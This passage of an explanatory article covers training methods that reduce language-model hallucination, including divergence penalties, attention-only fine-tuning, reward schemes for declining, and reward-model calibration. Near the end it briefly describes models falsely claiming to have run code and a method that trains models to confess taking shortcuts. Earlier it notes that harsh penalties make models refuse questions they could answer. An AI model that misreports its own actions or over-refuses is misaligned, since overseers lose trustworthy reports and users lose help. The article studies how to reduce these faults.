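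A model can also become cautious without matched examples. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 refused 243 of the biographies, about as many as the most cautious model in the table, yet made 6,100 supported claims. It went through much more training, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of that training helped.

Matching has another drawback, because developers sometimes want fine-tuning to add new facts. Kaplan and colleagues let the model learn them but penalize it for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself:

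loss = loss on the new examples + λ × divergence from the earlier copy

This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. If new facts aren't needed, developers can train only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The model then learned how to answer while learning only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Neither method is meant to teach a model to decline questions it could never answer.

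### Rewarding honest answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline to answer without anyone listing what it has learned, since its own attempts show which questions it tends to get wrong. Goldberg points out that if the model never says "I don't know", training has no such answers to reward. He suggests starting with some examples of declining and then using rewards that are high for correct answers, fairly low for declining and strongly negative for mistakes. If the penalty for mistakes is too severe, the model will refuse questions it could have answered.

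For long answers, developers often use a second model to predict the reward, and that model can hallucinate too. Kang and colleagues found that its scores for unfamiliar material drift toward the scores of the unfamiliar examples it trained on. If those examples were mostly correct, the model will give high scores to invented biographies. They trained reward models to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, which made reinforcement learning more effective at reducing false claims in biographies and in plot summaries of books and films.

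Invented actions should be easier to catch than invented facts. A developer can compare a model's claim to have run code with the log of what it actually ran, and penalize any mismatch without knowing what the model learned in pretraining. A claim to have worn a blue blazer can be rejected without a log, because a language model has no body. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.
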